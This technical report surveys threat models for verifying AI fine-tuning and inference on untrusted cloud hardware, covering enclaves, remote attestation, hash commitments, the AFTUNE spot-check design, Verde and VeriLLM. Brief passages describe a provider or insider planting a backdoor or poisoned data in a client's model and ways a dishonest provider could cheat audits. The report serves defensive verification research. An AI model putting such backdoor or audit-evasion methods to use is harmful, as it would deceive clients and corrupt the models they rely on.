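# Threat models for verifiable AI training and inference on untrusted cloud infrastructure

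## Outsourced training and inference, enclaves and hashes

Organizations often rent large AI models. A cloud company trains the model on the customer's data, runs it on its own machines and returns the answers. Verifiable training and inference is the study of how the customer can get evidence that the company did the work it charged for. In this section, the client orders the work, supplies the data and settings, and audits the result, and the provider carries out the work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of examples. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer.

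*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider might cheat on a fine-tuning job. A client supplies 100,000 examples and pays for three epochs, or full passes through the data. The provider keeps the weights, and the client queries the model through an API. The provider does a sixth of the work by training for one epoch on half the examples, then bills for the whole job. The resulting model may still pass a rough check, though it will do worse on rare cases and on examples outside the training set.

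The client knows its own dataset, the settings it requested and the answers it receives, but not how many steps the provider ran, on which examples, or from which base model. When it queries the API, it cannot tell whether the answer comes from its fine-tuned model, a cheaper model or a cache of old replies. As Jin and colleagues point out, tests of a model's behavior cover only the threats that the testers already know, and they cannot establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure. An honest provider that cannot hand over the weights also has no way to prove its honesty.

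### What a training step computes

Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of examples. With batches of 16, the size Jin and colleagues used in their experiments, the contracted job takes 18,750 steps and the shortened one takes 3,125.

Each step has three stages. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and layer *l* computes *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the layer's input, *θ* its parameters (the weights) and *y* the output that goes to the next layer. Comparing the final output with the correct answers yields a single number, the loss. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally the optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters, computes

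(*θ*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁) = Update(*θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ, ∇*θ*ₜ, *η*)

Here ∇*θ*ₜ is the gradient at step *t*, *η* stands for settings such as the learning rate, and *s* is the optimizer's running record. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two numbers in *s* for every parameter, so *s* is twice the size of the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of *θ*ₜ and *s*ₜ. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the settings and the next examples in the right order can check the training by repeating the following steps, which should give the same numbers apart from small rounding differences between machines.

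### Integrity and confidentiality

The client in the example has no assurance of integrity, meaning that the provider did the work as agreed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) defines computational integrity as assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. Confidentiality is assurance that nobody else read the data or the weights. Either can fail without the other. A provider could train faithfully for three epochs and then sell a copy of the client's examples, which would break confidentiality but not integrity. If it kept the examples private but stopped after the first epoch, only integrity would fail.

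Confidentiality and integrity are easy to confuse because the same hardware serves both purposes, and the industry calls its use "confidential computing". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), for instance, is mainly about keeping prompts and weights hidden from the company that owns the machines. The main concern here is integrity. AFTUNE, the auditing design that Jin and colleagues propose, runs training on ordinary hardware that the provider controls, so it doesn't stop the provider from reading the client's examples. It does keep the provider's weights secret from the client, who can have the work checked without seeing them.

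### The parts of a threat model

No evidence of integrity holds against every adversary, so a threat model defines the one the designers meant to resist. It covers the adversary's powers, knowledge and goals, and the assumptions and exclusions on which the defense depends.

In AFTUNE's threat model, the adversary is the provider, which may be dishonest or compromised by an intruder. It may control all software and equipment outside the protected hardware, knows the full design, including how the checks work, and wants to manipulate training or inference undetected. The client assumes that the provider's machines have working protected hardware and that the provider has published a fingerprint of the base model. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware and on the cryptographic functions.

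A threat model's exclusions can matter more than the attacker powers it lists. Intel's TDX aims to protect virtual machines from a malicious host, but *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that TDX's security objectives exclude availability, because the host can always refuse the resources that the protected machine needs. A provider can therefore refuse to run an audit, and the hardware cannot force it to comply. The client would then have no evidence either way and would have to rely on the contract or common sense to interpret the refusal.

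### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody should be able to find two different files that give the same one. Changing a single letter gives an unrelated string. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same holds for a file of several billion weights, so a client can compare 64-character hashes instead of the files themselves.

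A commitment is a hash handed over in advance. Suppose the provider saves the parameters it holds after step 8, hashes the file and sends the hash to the client. A month later the client asks to have that file checked. If the provider produces the original, the hash matches; if it produces an edited version, the hash does not. Meanwhile the client has learned nothing useful about the weights, since the only known way to work back from a hash is to guess the file and try it. (Where there are few possible files, guessing is easy. A client that received the hash of either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and compare, so a commitment to a short message needs a long random number mixed in.)

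A commitment fixes a value but does not show that the value is right. A provider could skip the training, hash invented numbers, and later produce the same numbers, and the hash would match. Somebody still has to redo some of the computation where the provider cannot interfere with it and the client cannot copy the weights.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is code and memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor encrypts the enclave's data as it leaves the chip and disables debugging tools that could observe or alter the program. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. These proofs need no special hardware, but Jin and colleagues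 cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for a single token (a word or word fragment) from a model with 13 billion parameters.

Processor enclaves isolate either a single application, as Intel SGX does, or a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do. The second type is called a confidential virtual machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that TDX relies on SGX enclaves to sign its reports.

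Isolation would be of little use to a distant client that could not tell an enclave from an ordinary program imitating one. Remote attestation addresses this. It depends on the enclave's measurement, a hash of the code and initial data loaded into it. For TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how the machine takes measurements and *SoK* (2025) how it signs them. Together with the client's part, the sequence runs as follows:

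1. The provider's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, loads the initial code and data into protected memory. Intel's TDX module records their hash in a register, and the hypervisor then closes the build, after which the register stays fixed.
2. Software that starts later goes into four further registers. Each update replaces the old value with SHA-384(old value ‖ new value), where ‖ means "followed by", so the final value depends on every item and on the order in which the items came.
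3. The client sends a nonce, a random number that the provider could not have predicted.
4. The TDX module produces a report that contains the measurements and the nonce.
5. A small SGX enclave, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The client verifies the signature through a chain of certificates. The machine's provisioning key vouches for the attestation key, and Intel vouches for the provisioning key. The client also checks that the nonce is its own and that Intel has not revoked the certificates.
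7. The client compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the task.

The last comparison is only as reliable as the expected values. A client that can build the enclave's program from public source code can compute the hash itself. If it takes both the program and the hash from the provider, a match shows only that the provider ran the program it supplied. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues separate the role of supplying expected values, the "reference value provider", from that of the party whose machine is being examined.

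A valid report also does not establish that the program is free of mistakes. The nonce dates only the signature, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may have recorded the measured values long before it signed them. Most importantly, the integrity of the procedure depends on keeping the attestation key secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign reports for enclaves that do not exist. Birkholz and colleagues also observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so people often trust devices on their own premises and distrust those that belong to others. A cloud client always relies on devices that belong to someone else. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes risks that remain for users even when suppliers follow all of its guidelines.

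### How the GPU depends on the processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), separate devices that receive data from the main processor over a connection called PCIe. A processor enclave protects only the processor and its memory. NVIDIA extended this protection to the GPU by introducing GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

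Gu and colleagues found that the GPU's protection cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine on the processor. That virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full rights to configure the device. NVIDIA's driver, running inside it, negotiates a shared secret with the GPU, and both sides derive encryption keys from that secret. The virtual machine encrypts each piece of data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a region of its own memory that a hardware firewall protects from the host. Gu and colleagues also found that some of the bookkeeping data sent with commands is unencrypted, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands, which may partly undermine integrity.

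The GPU has its own attestation procedure. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each device at manufacture. At startup the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine obtains the certificates, substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case the driver has supplied a false one, and compares the records with reference values from NVIDIA. Because this program runs on the processor, inside the virtual machine, an attacker who controls the virtual machine also controls the result of the GPU check. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection as well. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters, makes the same dependence explicit by treating the processor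 as the anchor of the combined report. A client must therefore accept the processor's report before it can rely on the GPU's.

Sources disagree on whether NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory. *C8s* says that it does. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to process them, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) likewise reports that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. The second account seems more reliable for the H100 because it rests on closer study of the device. If so, the firewall and the physical package keep intruders out of the memory, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both GPU memory and NVLink, though no Blackwell machine was available to test this.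 In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead of encrypting NVLink traffic on Blackwell machines.

Jin and colleagues call running the whole job inside an enclave impractical, but their figures are for processor enclaves, not ones that include GPUs. Training ViT-Large, a modest image model, took 210.7 seconds entirely inside a processor enclave and 6.8 seconds without one. The enclave also had only 16 gigabytes of memory, while the parameters of Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tested, need about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. On a single machine with eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slowed training by only 10 to 13 percent and well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent. Both work for a company named Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure,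 but their comparisons varied only whether confidential mode was on.

Speed alone is therefore a weaker reason to keep training outside the enclave than the ViT-Large result suggests. The better reason is the hardware that providers have. Large training jobs run across many machines, a case Asad and Grunseid did not measure, and often across several kinds of accelerator. Jin and colleagues observe that enclave support is inconsistent across these accelerators. Processor enclaves are widely available, so AFTUNE trains on ordinary accelerators and uses processor enclaves only to recheck parts of the training afterwards.

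## What the adversary controls, knows and wants

In AFTUNE's threat model, a dishonest or compromised provider controls everything outside the enclave, which is nearly everything in a data center. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running models in confidential virtual machines, a platform operator normally controls the physical host and its firmware, the software that launches virtual machines, GPU assignment, the network, storage and monitoring.

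### Everything outside the enclave

The hypervisor and the host operating system control when an enclave starts, how much processor time it gets and when it stops. Boot firmware runs before both, so a provider that changes the firmware can change whatever the host loads afterwards. The provider controls the network, so it can delay or discard messages between client and enclave, but it cannot read them without the channel's key. The provider can also see from the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, when an audit begins and how long it runs.

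AFTUNE does not require attestation reports from the GPUs that do the training. A provider can run a smaller model on these GPUs or give them to another customer, then hide this by editing its logs, which are ordinary files. Loss curves and bills for GPU hours also come from the provider, so they are not independent evidence.

The provider also stores the evidence. AFTUNE divides a job into blocks, each covering consecutive layers over consecutive training steps. At the edges of every block, the provider saves the boundary states: the activations (the values passed from layer to layer), gradients, parameters and optimizer state. An enclave can later recompute a block from these files, which stay on the provider's disks until then.

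The provider computes the hashes of the boundary states itself, so it could commit to invented values. Jin and colleagues raise this objection and answer that each block's values must agree with those of its neighbors. The chain of neighbors leads back to values that the provider could not tailor to this job: the client's data, which the client can hash itself, and the base model, whose hash the provider published before the contract.

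Launching a training job in an enclave does not by itself prove how the finished model was produced. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. The paper notes that an ordinary attestation report describes the program at launch and usually omits the dataset, which may not have arrived yet. An auditor would have to run the training again to connect such a report to the finished model. The paper's system signs a record for each operation on the data, binding together the hashes of its input, code and output.

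Guo and colleagues also have to consider participants who collude. AFTUNE has only two parties, and its threat model treats everyone on the provider's side as one adversary, so a data center subcontractor who conspires with a systems administrator gives that adversary no extra power.

### A public design and two secrets

AFTUNE assumes that the adversary knows its full design. This follows a rule the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. A stolen key is much easier to replace than a method that thousands of machines use.

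AFTUNE's method cannot be kept secret from the provider, because the provider runs the recording software, negotiates the block size with the client and can download the published code. The client also needs the code to be public in order to compute the enclave's expected measurement.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) considers a company's model running on a hostile user's device, rather than a user's workload running on a hostile provider's cloud. The adversary controls the operating system, memory and GPU, and can read and change all traffic between the GPU and the enclave. It knows the model's architecture and the security protocol, and lacks only the secret keys inside the enclave.

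AFTUNE also depends on secret keys, including the attestation key and the key that encrypts the channel between client and enclave. Guo and colleagues explain that an adversary that extracts a channel key after attestation can send whatever it likes and still appear to be the attested program. They propose to reduce the number of secrets with an "exclave", an environment whose results stay trustworthy even if the operator reads everything inside it. Its signing key stays in hardware that no software can reach. Exclaves need changes to proprietary firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version on existing AMD processors, where it reduced training throughput by less than 12 percent. The idea seems to suit AFTUNE, where the harm would come from the provider signing false results. The provider could do little harm by reading the weights in the enclave, since it already owns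 them.

The client needs to hide which blocks it will check only until the provider's commitments are fixed. The provider learns the choice at audit time, when it has to load the chosen block into the enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend waiting to audit until training has finished and all commitments are in. If the client starts earlier, the provider can observe how often the enclave runs and which blocks it requests, and can then cheat where the client seems to check rarely. A client that must audit during training can choose blocks uniformly at random, or change its pattern often enough that old observations don't help the provider predict the next checks.

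### Savers, saboteurs and insiders

A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat enough to noticeably reduce its costs. It might skip training steps or serve a cheaper model. Jin and colleagues suggest that clients estimate the smallest substitution that would be worthwhile for the provider, since replacing a few layers with weaker ones probably saves too little. The client can then check often enough to catch anything larger.

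Some experimental evidence supports this reasoning. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. The noise makes the model worse, so a profit-driven company has an incentive to leave it out while still claiming to protect privacy. They forged gradients in a limited number of steps to measure how much quality a company could recover this way. With fewer than 50 forged steps, which was under 1 percent of the training in their language-model tests, the model improved little or not at all. They use 50 as a working threshold for the attacks they tried and do not claim that all rare cheating is harmless.

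A saboteur may need to tamper with far less than a provider that cheats to save computation. It might want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. A backdoor's value doesn't depend on how much computation it saves, so altering one set of parameters at one step could be enough. Jin and colleagues advise a higher rate of checking when the provider may be actively malicious, and suggest that an extremely cautious client check every block.

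A lone insider intends sabotage and has an employee's access. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a malicious employee adds poisoned data to the training set and removes it after training. The company's managers may not know. AFTUNE's threat model grants the adversary everything the company controls, so it also covers an employee who can reach only part of that. An outside intruder is in much the same position.

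Some deviations are unintentional, such as the bugs in training code and badly configured data preparation that Guo and colleagues mention. These would also cause a check to fail, so a failed check shows that the work differed from the agreement but not that anyone intended it.

### When a penalty deters

Let *G* be what the provider gains by cheating, *p* the probability that the client detects it, and *L* what the provider loses if that happens. A provider that cares only about its average profit will stay honest if

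*p* × *L* > *G*

Jin and colleagues calculated *p*, the probability of detection, for a fine-tuning job on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A client that checks 5 percent of the blocks has a 99.3 percent chance of catching a provider that skipped half of the steps, and an 87.3 percent chance of catching one that skipped a quarter. If the full job costs the provider $10,000 in computing, skipping half saves $5,000, so losing about $5,040 when caught is enough to deter it. Skipping a quarter saves $2,500, so a loss of about $2,860 is enough, even though detection is less likely.

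For this kind of cheating a general rule follows. Skipping a fraction *α* of the steps falsifies the same fraction of the blocks, so even one randomly chosen block exposes the provider with probability *α*. If the whole job costs *C*, the saving is *αC*, and the condition *αL* > *αC* reduces to *L* > *C*. As long as getting caught costs more than the entire job, skipping steps does not pay on any scale. (This assumes that a falsified block always fails its check and that the client can actually collect the penalty.)

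The rule fails for a saboteur, who can gain as much from a small change as from a large one. If the change affects a single block and the client checks 5 percent of blocks, the chance of detection, *p*, is about 5 percent, so the loss must be twenty times the gain to deter the attack. Jin and colleagues calculated a harder case, in which the adversary modifies a tenth of the parameters at one step and checking half of all blocks catches it only 50 percent of the time. A client that fears sabotage should rely on thorough checking, since few contracts could impose a large enough penalty.

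Deterrence also depends on who bears the loss. A contractual penalty falls on the company, while an insider who plants a backdoor risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, and an intruder in another country may risk nothing. Penalties can still persuade the company to supervise its staff and secure its machines.

Jin and colleagues argue that a single detection permanently destroys trust, which would make *L* very large. That seems optimistic for a big provider with few competitors, especially if it can plausibly blame a bug. A penalty written into the contract is more dependable. The contract should also count a refused audit as a failed one. Otherwise, a provider that learns the client has chosen a false block can decline to load it.

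### One honest provider, or an honest majority

AFTUNE asks the client to trust no one who runs the training, but it does ask for trust in the enclave's hardware. A client can avoid that by trusting in numbers instead. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, have the client give the same job to two or more providers, an arrangement called refereed delegation. If the results match, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client itself, finds out who is wrong:

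1. The providers send hashes of the checkpoints they saved during training, and the referee looks for the first one that differs. The providers rerun the stretch before it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until they have isolated a single step.
2. For that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where their records differ.
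3. If they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output, the referee computes that one operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers repeat less than 6 percent of the training. The referee does about a hundredth of the work that running the model would require. The client is certain to get the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong one if all of them are dishonest. If they all return the same wrong result, no dispute arises. This can happen without collusion, since two providers that independently stop after the first epoch would arrive at identical weights. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a supply of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for instance by renting from the same data center. They leave the payment of providers to future work.

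Honest providers must also produce results that match to the last bit. Ordinary GPUs do not guarantee this, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Verde's software keeps that order the same. On an A100 GPU, it increased inference time with Llama-3.1-8B by 98 percent and the time for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, by 126 percent. Hiring two providers at that speed costs the client roughly four to four and a half times as much as hiring one ordinary provider. The software so far supports only single-GPU setups.

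*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers an open network in which anyone may offer a machine for inference and the checkers may also be dishonest. Since most answers are correct, a checker could approve everything without doing any work and still collect its fee. VeriLLM therefore makes each checker commit to its own intermediate values before a random draw decides which of them it must reveal, so a checker that skipped the computation has no convincing values to reveal. The coordinating software may be dishonest as well, so it must publish a proof that it made the draw correctly.

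Checking inference takes little work because the checker already has the complete answer, and a language model can process a finished text in a single pass even though it writes one token at a time. This shortcut does not help with training. Wang and colleagues put the overhead at about 1 percent of inference. Their own timings for a short answer give a higher figure of 2.6 percent, with 33 milliseconds for the checker's pass and 1,278 for the inference.

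VeriLLM's sample rewards illustrate how penalties can deter cheating. A worker earns 6 units for an accepted answer and pays 2 for a rejected one, so being caught leaves it 8 units worse off. If honest work costs 4 units, cheating is less profitable than honest work once the chance of detection exceeds one half. In tests of four kinds of cheating, the detection rate was above 99.8 percent. A rejected worker can demand a second, larger group of checkers. It ends up with 6 units if it wins the appeal and loses 10 if it fails, compared with losing 2 if it accepts the verdict, so appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above one half. Honest workers also face some risk, because the chosen thresholds wrongly flagged 1.9 percent of honest runs.

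Wang and colleagues are not consistent about whom the client must trust. In their discussion of limitations, they require one honest checker per task, but their proof assumes an honest majority across the whole network. The proof's assumption is the safer one to rely on. By the proof's formula, if 60 percent of checkers are honest, a second group needs about 230 members to limit the risk of a wrong verdict to 1 percent. If each member uses 1 percent of the compute needed for the original inference, the group uses more than twice as much compute as the inference itself. If 90 percent are honest, 15 members are enough, which is still more than the ten machines used in the experiments.

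### What each design costs and leaves out

The table compares these designs with the ones that rely on enclaves and with zero-knowledge proofs.

| Design | Who must be honest | What the client trusts | What it leaves out | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job inside an enclave | Suppliers of the enclave's software and of the expected measurements | Processor and GPU hardware | Side channels, physical attacks, faulty programs | 10–13% for training on the newest GPUs; 8–9 times the training time on processors alone |
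| Enclave with an untrusted GPU | No one who runs the GPU | Processor enclave, random checks | Rare forged gradients | 4.4–14.9% |
| AFTUNE: later recomputation in an enclave | No one who runs the training | Processor enclave, published base-model hash, hidden choice of blocks | Unchecked blocks, attacks on enclaves and hashes | 11–36% for fine-tuning language models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No one, though many schemes need a trusted setup | The mathematics of the proof | Large models, in practice | 1,000 to 10,000 times or more |
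| Verde | At least one provider | Exactly repeatable arithmetic | Collusion of all providers, secrecy of the weights | 2 to 10 times in total |
| VeriLLM | A majority of all checkers | Blockchain contract, calibrated thresholds | Training, secrecy of the weights | About 1% per checker |

Side channels are indirect leaks, for example through timing. The low figure for a whole job in an enclave comes from Asad and Grunseid, who measured it on a single machine with Blackwell GPUs. As Ge and colleagues note, older GPUs such as the A100 have no enclave support, and companies replace their GPUs slowly. Their alternative keeps the model, the optimizer and the random noise in a processor enclave, sends the gradient calculation to an ordinary GPU and rechecks some of the results. Its overhead looks lower than AFTUNE's, but they measured it against private training, which is slower to begin with. AFTUNE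 also uses a lot of storage. For full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues recorded at least 131 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, and at that rate three epochs on 100,000 examples would fill about 19 terabytes.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust in anyone's honesty, but their computational overhead rules them out for large models. Ge and colleagues cite an overhead of more than 1,000 times for a model with only 10 million parameters. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at 10,000 times or more, and mention that proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network with 125 million parameters.

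In most cases, the choice then depends on whether the weights are secret. In Verde, every provider needs the model and the referee needs access to its starting parameters, while VeriLLM distributes copies of the model across a network of strangers. A company that sells access to a secret model could accept neither arrangement, so its clients must rely on enclaves. If the provider has the newest GPUs, the client can ask it to run the whole job inside an enclave. Otherwise, AFTUNE's later checks are more realistic. If the weights are already public, Verde offers a stronger guarantee without special hardware, at about four times the price.

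None of these designs guarantees availability, and both NVIDIA's and Intel's threat models exclude it. VeriLLM can at least expose a failure to respond, because missed deadlines appear on the public record, but it too needs an honest checker to be available.

None of them guarantees that a correctly run model will behave well, either. If someone added poisoned examples to the client's dataset before the client hashed it, the provider would train on them correctly and every check would pass. NVIDIA likewise excludes vulnerable inference code and a malicious system image supplied by the model's owner, either of which would run exactly as measured. A model can also give false or harmful answers without any tampering, and the evidence would then show only that the answers came from the agreed model.

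## How an enclave spot-checks work done outside it

An enclave with 16 gigabytes of memory, the size used in AFTUNE's tests, could not recheck a whole training step of Llama-3.1-8B at once. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory, leaving no room for gradients or activations. The step therefore has to be split into pieces that an enclave can load and recompute one at a time.

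### Dividing the job into blocks

Training forms a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. AFTUNE groups *B*_L consecutive layers and *B*_S consecutive steps, and each combination of a layer group and a step group is a block. A model with *L* layers that trains for *T* steps has

*N* = ⌈*L* / *B*_L⌉ × ⌈*T* / *B*_S⌉

blocks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the tests, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples in batches of 16, which makes 128 steps. The model has 32 transformer layers, the repeated units that hold most of its weights. Blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps therefore give 8 × 16 = 128 blocks, or slightly more if the input and output layers form a group of their own. Each block involves about an eighth of the weights, roughly 2 gigabytes, which leaves the enclave room to work.

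To recompute a block, the enclave needs everything that entered it from the neighboring blocks. The boundary states therefore consist of:

- for every step, the activations that enter the block's first layer and leave its last layer
- for every step, the gradients at the same two edges
- the parameters and optimizer state of the block's layers, before its first step and after its last

The provider does not save anything inside a block, since the enclave can recompute it. If one block ends at layer 4 and the next starts at layer 5, the output of the first is the input of the second, so the provider saves and hashes it once. Eight blocks therefore need nine sets of activations per step instead of sixteen.

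Saving the parameters at every boundary would take a lot of space, so in the main tests the provider saved a checkpoint only for every eighth step group, which made two in the whole run. If the client asks for a block that starts between checkpoints, the provider's GPU repeats the training from the previous checkpoint. The resulting parameters must be identical to the last bit, or their hash will not match the one from the original run. For Llama this preparation took at most 15.1 seconds. Repeating the training works only if the GPU gives identical results each time, and some operations do not. DINOv2-Giant, an image model in the same tests, has a few such operations, so Jin and colleagues put the layers containing them in separate blocks and saved a checkpoint at every boundary.

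### From saved files to a commitment

An ordinary hash function reads a file from beginning to end, which is slow for arrays of many millions of numbers. AFTUNE splits each array into chunks, of 3,072 numbers each in the case of Llama. The GPU hashes all the chunks at the same time, and the processor then hashes the list of results:

H(*X*) = H(*h*₀ ‖ *h*₁ ‖ … ‖ *h*ₘ₋₁)

An array of a million numbers has 326 chunks. Changing one number changes the hash of its chunk and therefore the final hash. Swapping two chunks also changes the final hash. Even with this shortcut, hashing typically accounts for most of the added training time, because training pauses while the GPU computes the hashes.

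The provider sends the final hashes to the client as its commitments. The 2,048-example run produces roughly 3,000 of these hashes at 32 bytes each, so the client receives about 100 kilobytes, while 146 gigabytes of files stay with the provider.

Other designs use a Merkle tree to reduce the commitment to a single hash. The provider hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a record belongs to the root, the provider supplies the record and the hash needed to complete the pair at each level, which means seven hashes for 128 records. *OVIG* (2026), a design in which a committee replays parts of a training run, uses such a tree and includes the step number in each record, so the provider cannot pass off the state from one step as that from another. AFTUNE's published pseudocode checks only that a hash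 belongs to the block's set of hashes. A careful implementation should also check that the hash belongs to the right step and layer.

### What the enclave compares

Once the client has the commitments, it chooses some blocks. The provider loads the files for each of them into an enclave whose measurement the client has verified, and the enclave does the following:

1. It hashes the parameters and optimizer state from the start of the block. If the hashes differ from those the client received, the check fails.
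2. For the first step, it loads the activations at both edges and the gradients that arrive from above, and checks their hashes in the same way.
3. It runs the block's layers forward from the incoming activations and compares its own output with the recorded output.
4. It runs the backward pass from the incoming gradients and compares the gradients that leave the block.
5. It applies the optimizer's rule to get the new parameters, then moves on to the next step.
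6. It compares the resulting parameters and optimizer state with the recorded ones.

The enclave compares hashes exactly. It cannot do that with recomputed values, because a GPU and a processor round differently. As Ge and colleagues found with a similar arrangement, a checker that insisted on identical bits would reject every honest run. If *y* is the recorded output and *ŷ* the recomputed one, AFTUNE accepts the block when

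‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ ≤ *τ*

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and *τ* is the numerical tolerance. If the provider recorded (3, 4) and the enclave computes (3.001, 4), the difference has length 0.001, the recorded vector has length 5, and the relative error is 0.0002. (A cheat could try to hide a change smaller than *τ*, which is a separate problem.)

A matching hash, as with any commitment, shows only that the file has not changed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, another design for auditing fine-tuning, add that it does not certify the history before a checkpoint either. Three dishonest providers illustrate what each comparison contributes:

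- One sends made-up hashes with no files behind them. It fails the hash comparison, because it cannot find a file that fits.
- Another fills its files with random numbers and hashes those. Every hash matches, but the recomputed values are nowhere near the recorded ones.
- A third trains correctly on the wrong examples. Both comparisons succeed in most blocks, and the fraud shows only in the blocks at the bottom of the model, where the incoming data must match hashes that the client made from its own dataset.

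Commitments alone don't prove that training took place, because a provider can commit to random numbers with very little effort. The evidence comes from recomputation. Jin and colleagues also recommend recomputation for providers that cut epochs or return the base model, but they overstate what commitments show when they write that, in these cases, the existence of commitments already proves that training took place.

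### What recording and checking cost

The tests used NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and the enclaves ran on Intel Xeon processors. The table shows the overhead for two language models, with storage measured per 2,048 examples.

| Model | Block (layers × steps) | Extra training time | Storage | Enclave time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
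| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

Larger blocks have fewer edges to hash and store, so recording takes less computation and storage. The larger model has a lower percentage overhead because hashing takes up a smaller share of its training time.

These figures are for SGD, a simple optimizer. AdamW, which is more common for language models, has a larger optimizer state to save and hash. For Llama with blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps, AdamW raised the extra training time to 33 percent, the storage to 207 gigabytes and the time per check to 83 seconds. Jin and colleagues could not run Qwen3-14B with AdamW, because it did not fit in their GPU's memory.

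Most of the storage goes to activations and gradients. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, the provider still stored 115 gigabytes, even though it no longer had to save full copies of the weights at each checkpoint. Keeping fewer checkpoints would therefore save little storage, but dividing the model into fewer layer groups would save more.

Checking is much slower than training. Without AFTUNE, the GPU finished all 128 blocks of the Llama run in 62.8 seconds, or about half a second per block. The enclave takes 48 seconds to check one block, nearly a hundred times as long, so checking all of them would take 1.7 hours of enclave time. Because the enclave reads each block's inputs from the saved files, the checks don't depend on one another, and a client could split them among ten enclaves and finish in about ten minutes.

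*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020), an older design that also combines GPU training with random checks in an enclave, can check some operations with less computation. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. To test whether *C* = *AB*, the enclave can pick a random vector *r* and see whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes on the order of *n*² operations instead of *n*³, and a wrong *C* almost always fails. The method made checks up to twice as fast on one family of image models. However, it relies on exact arithmetic, such as whole numbers modulo a prime, so it doesn't transfer directly to the rounded values that AFTUNE compares.

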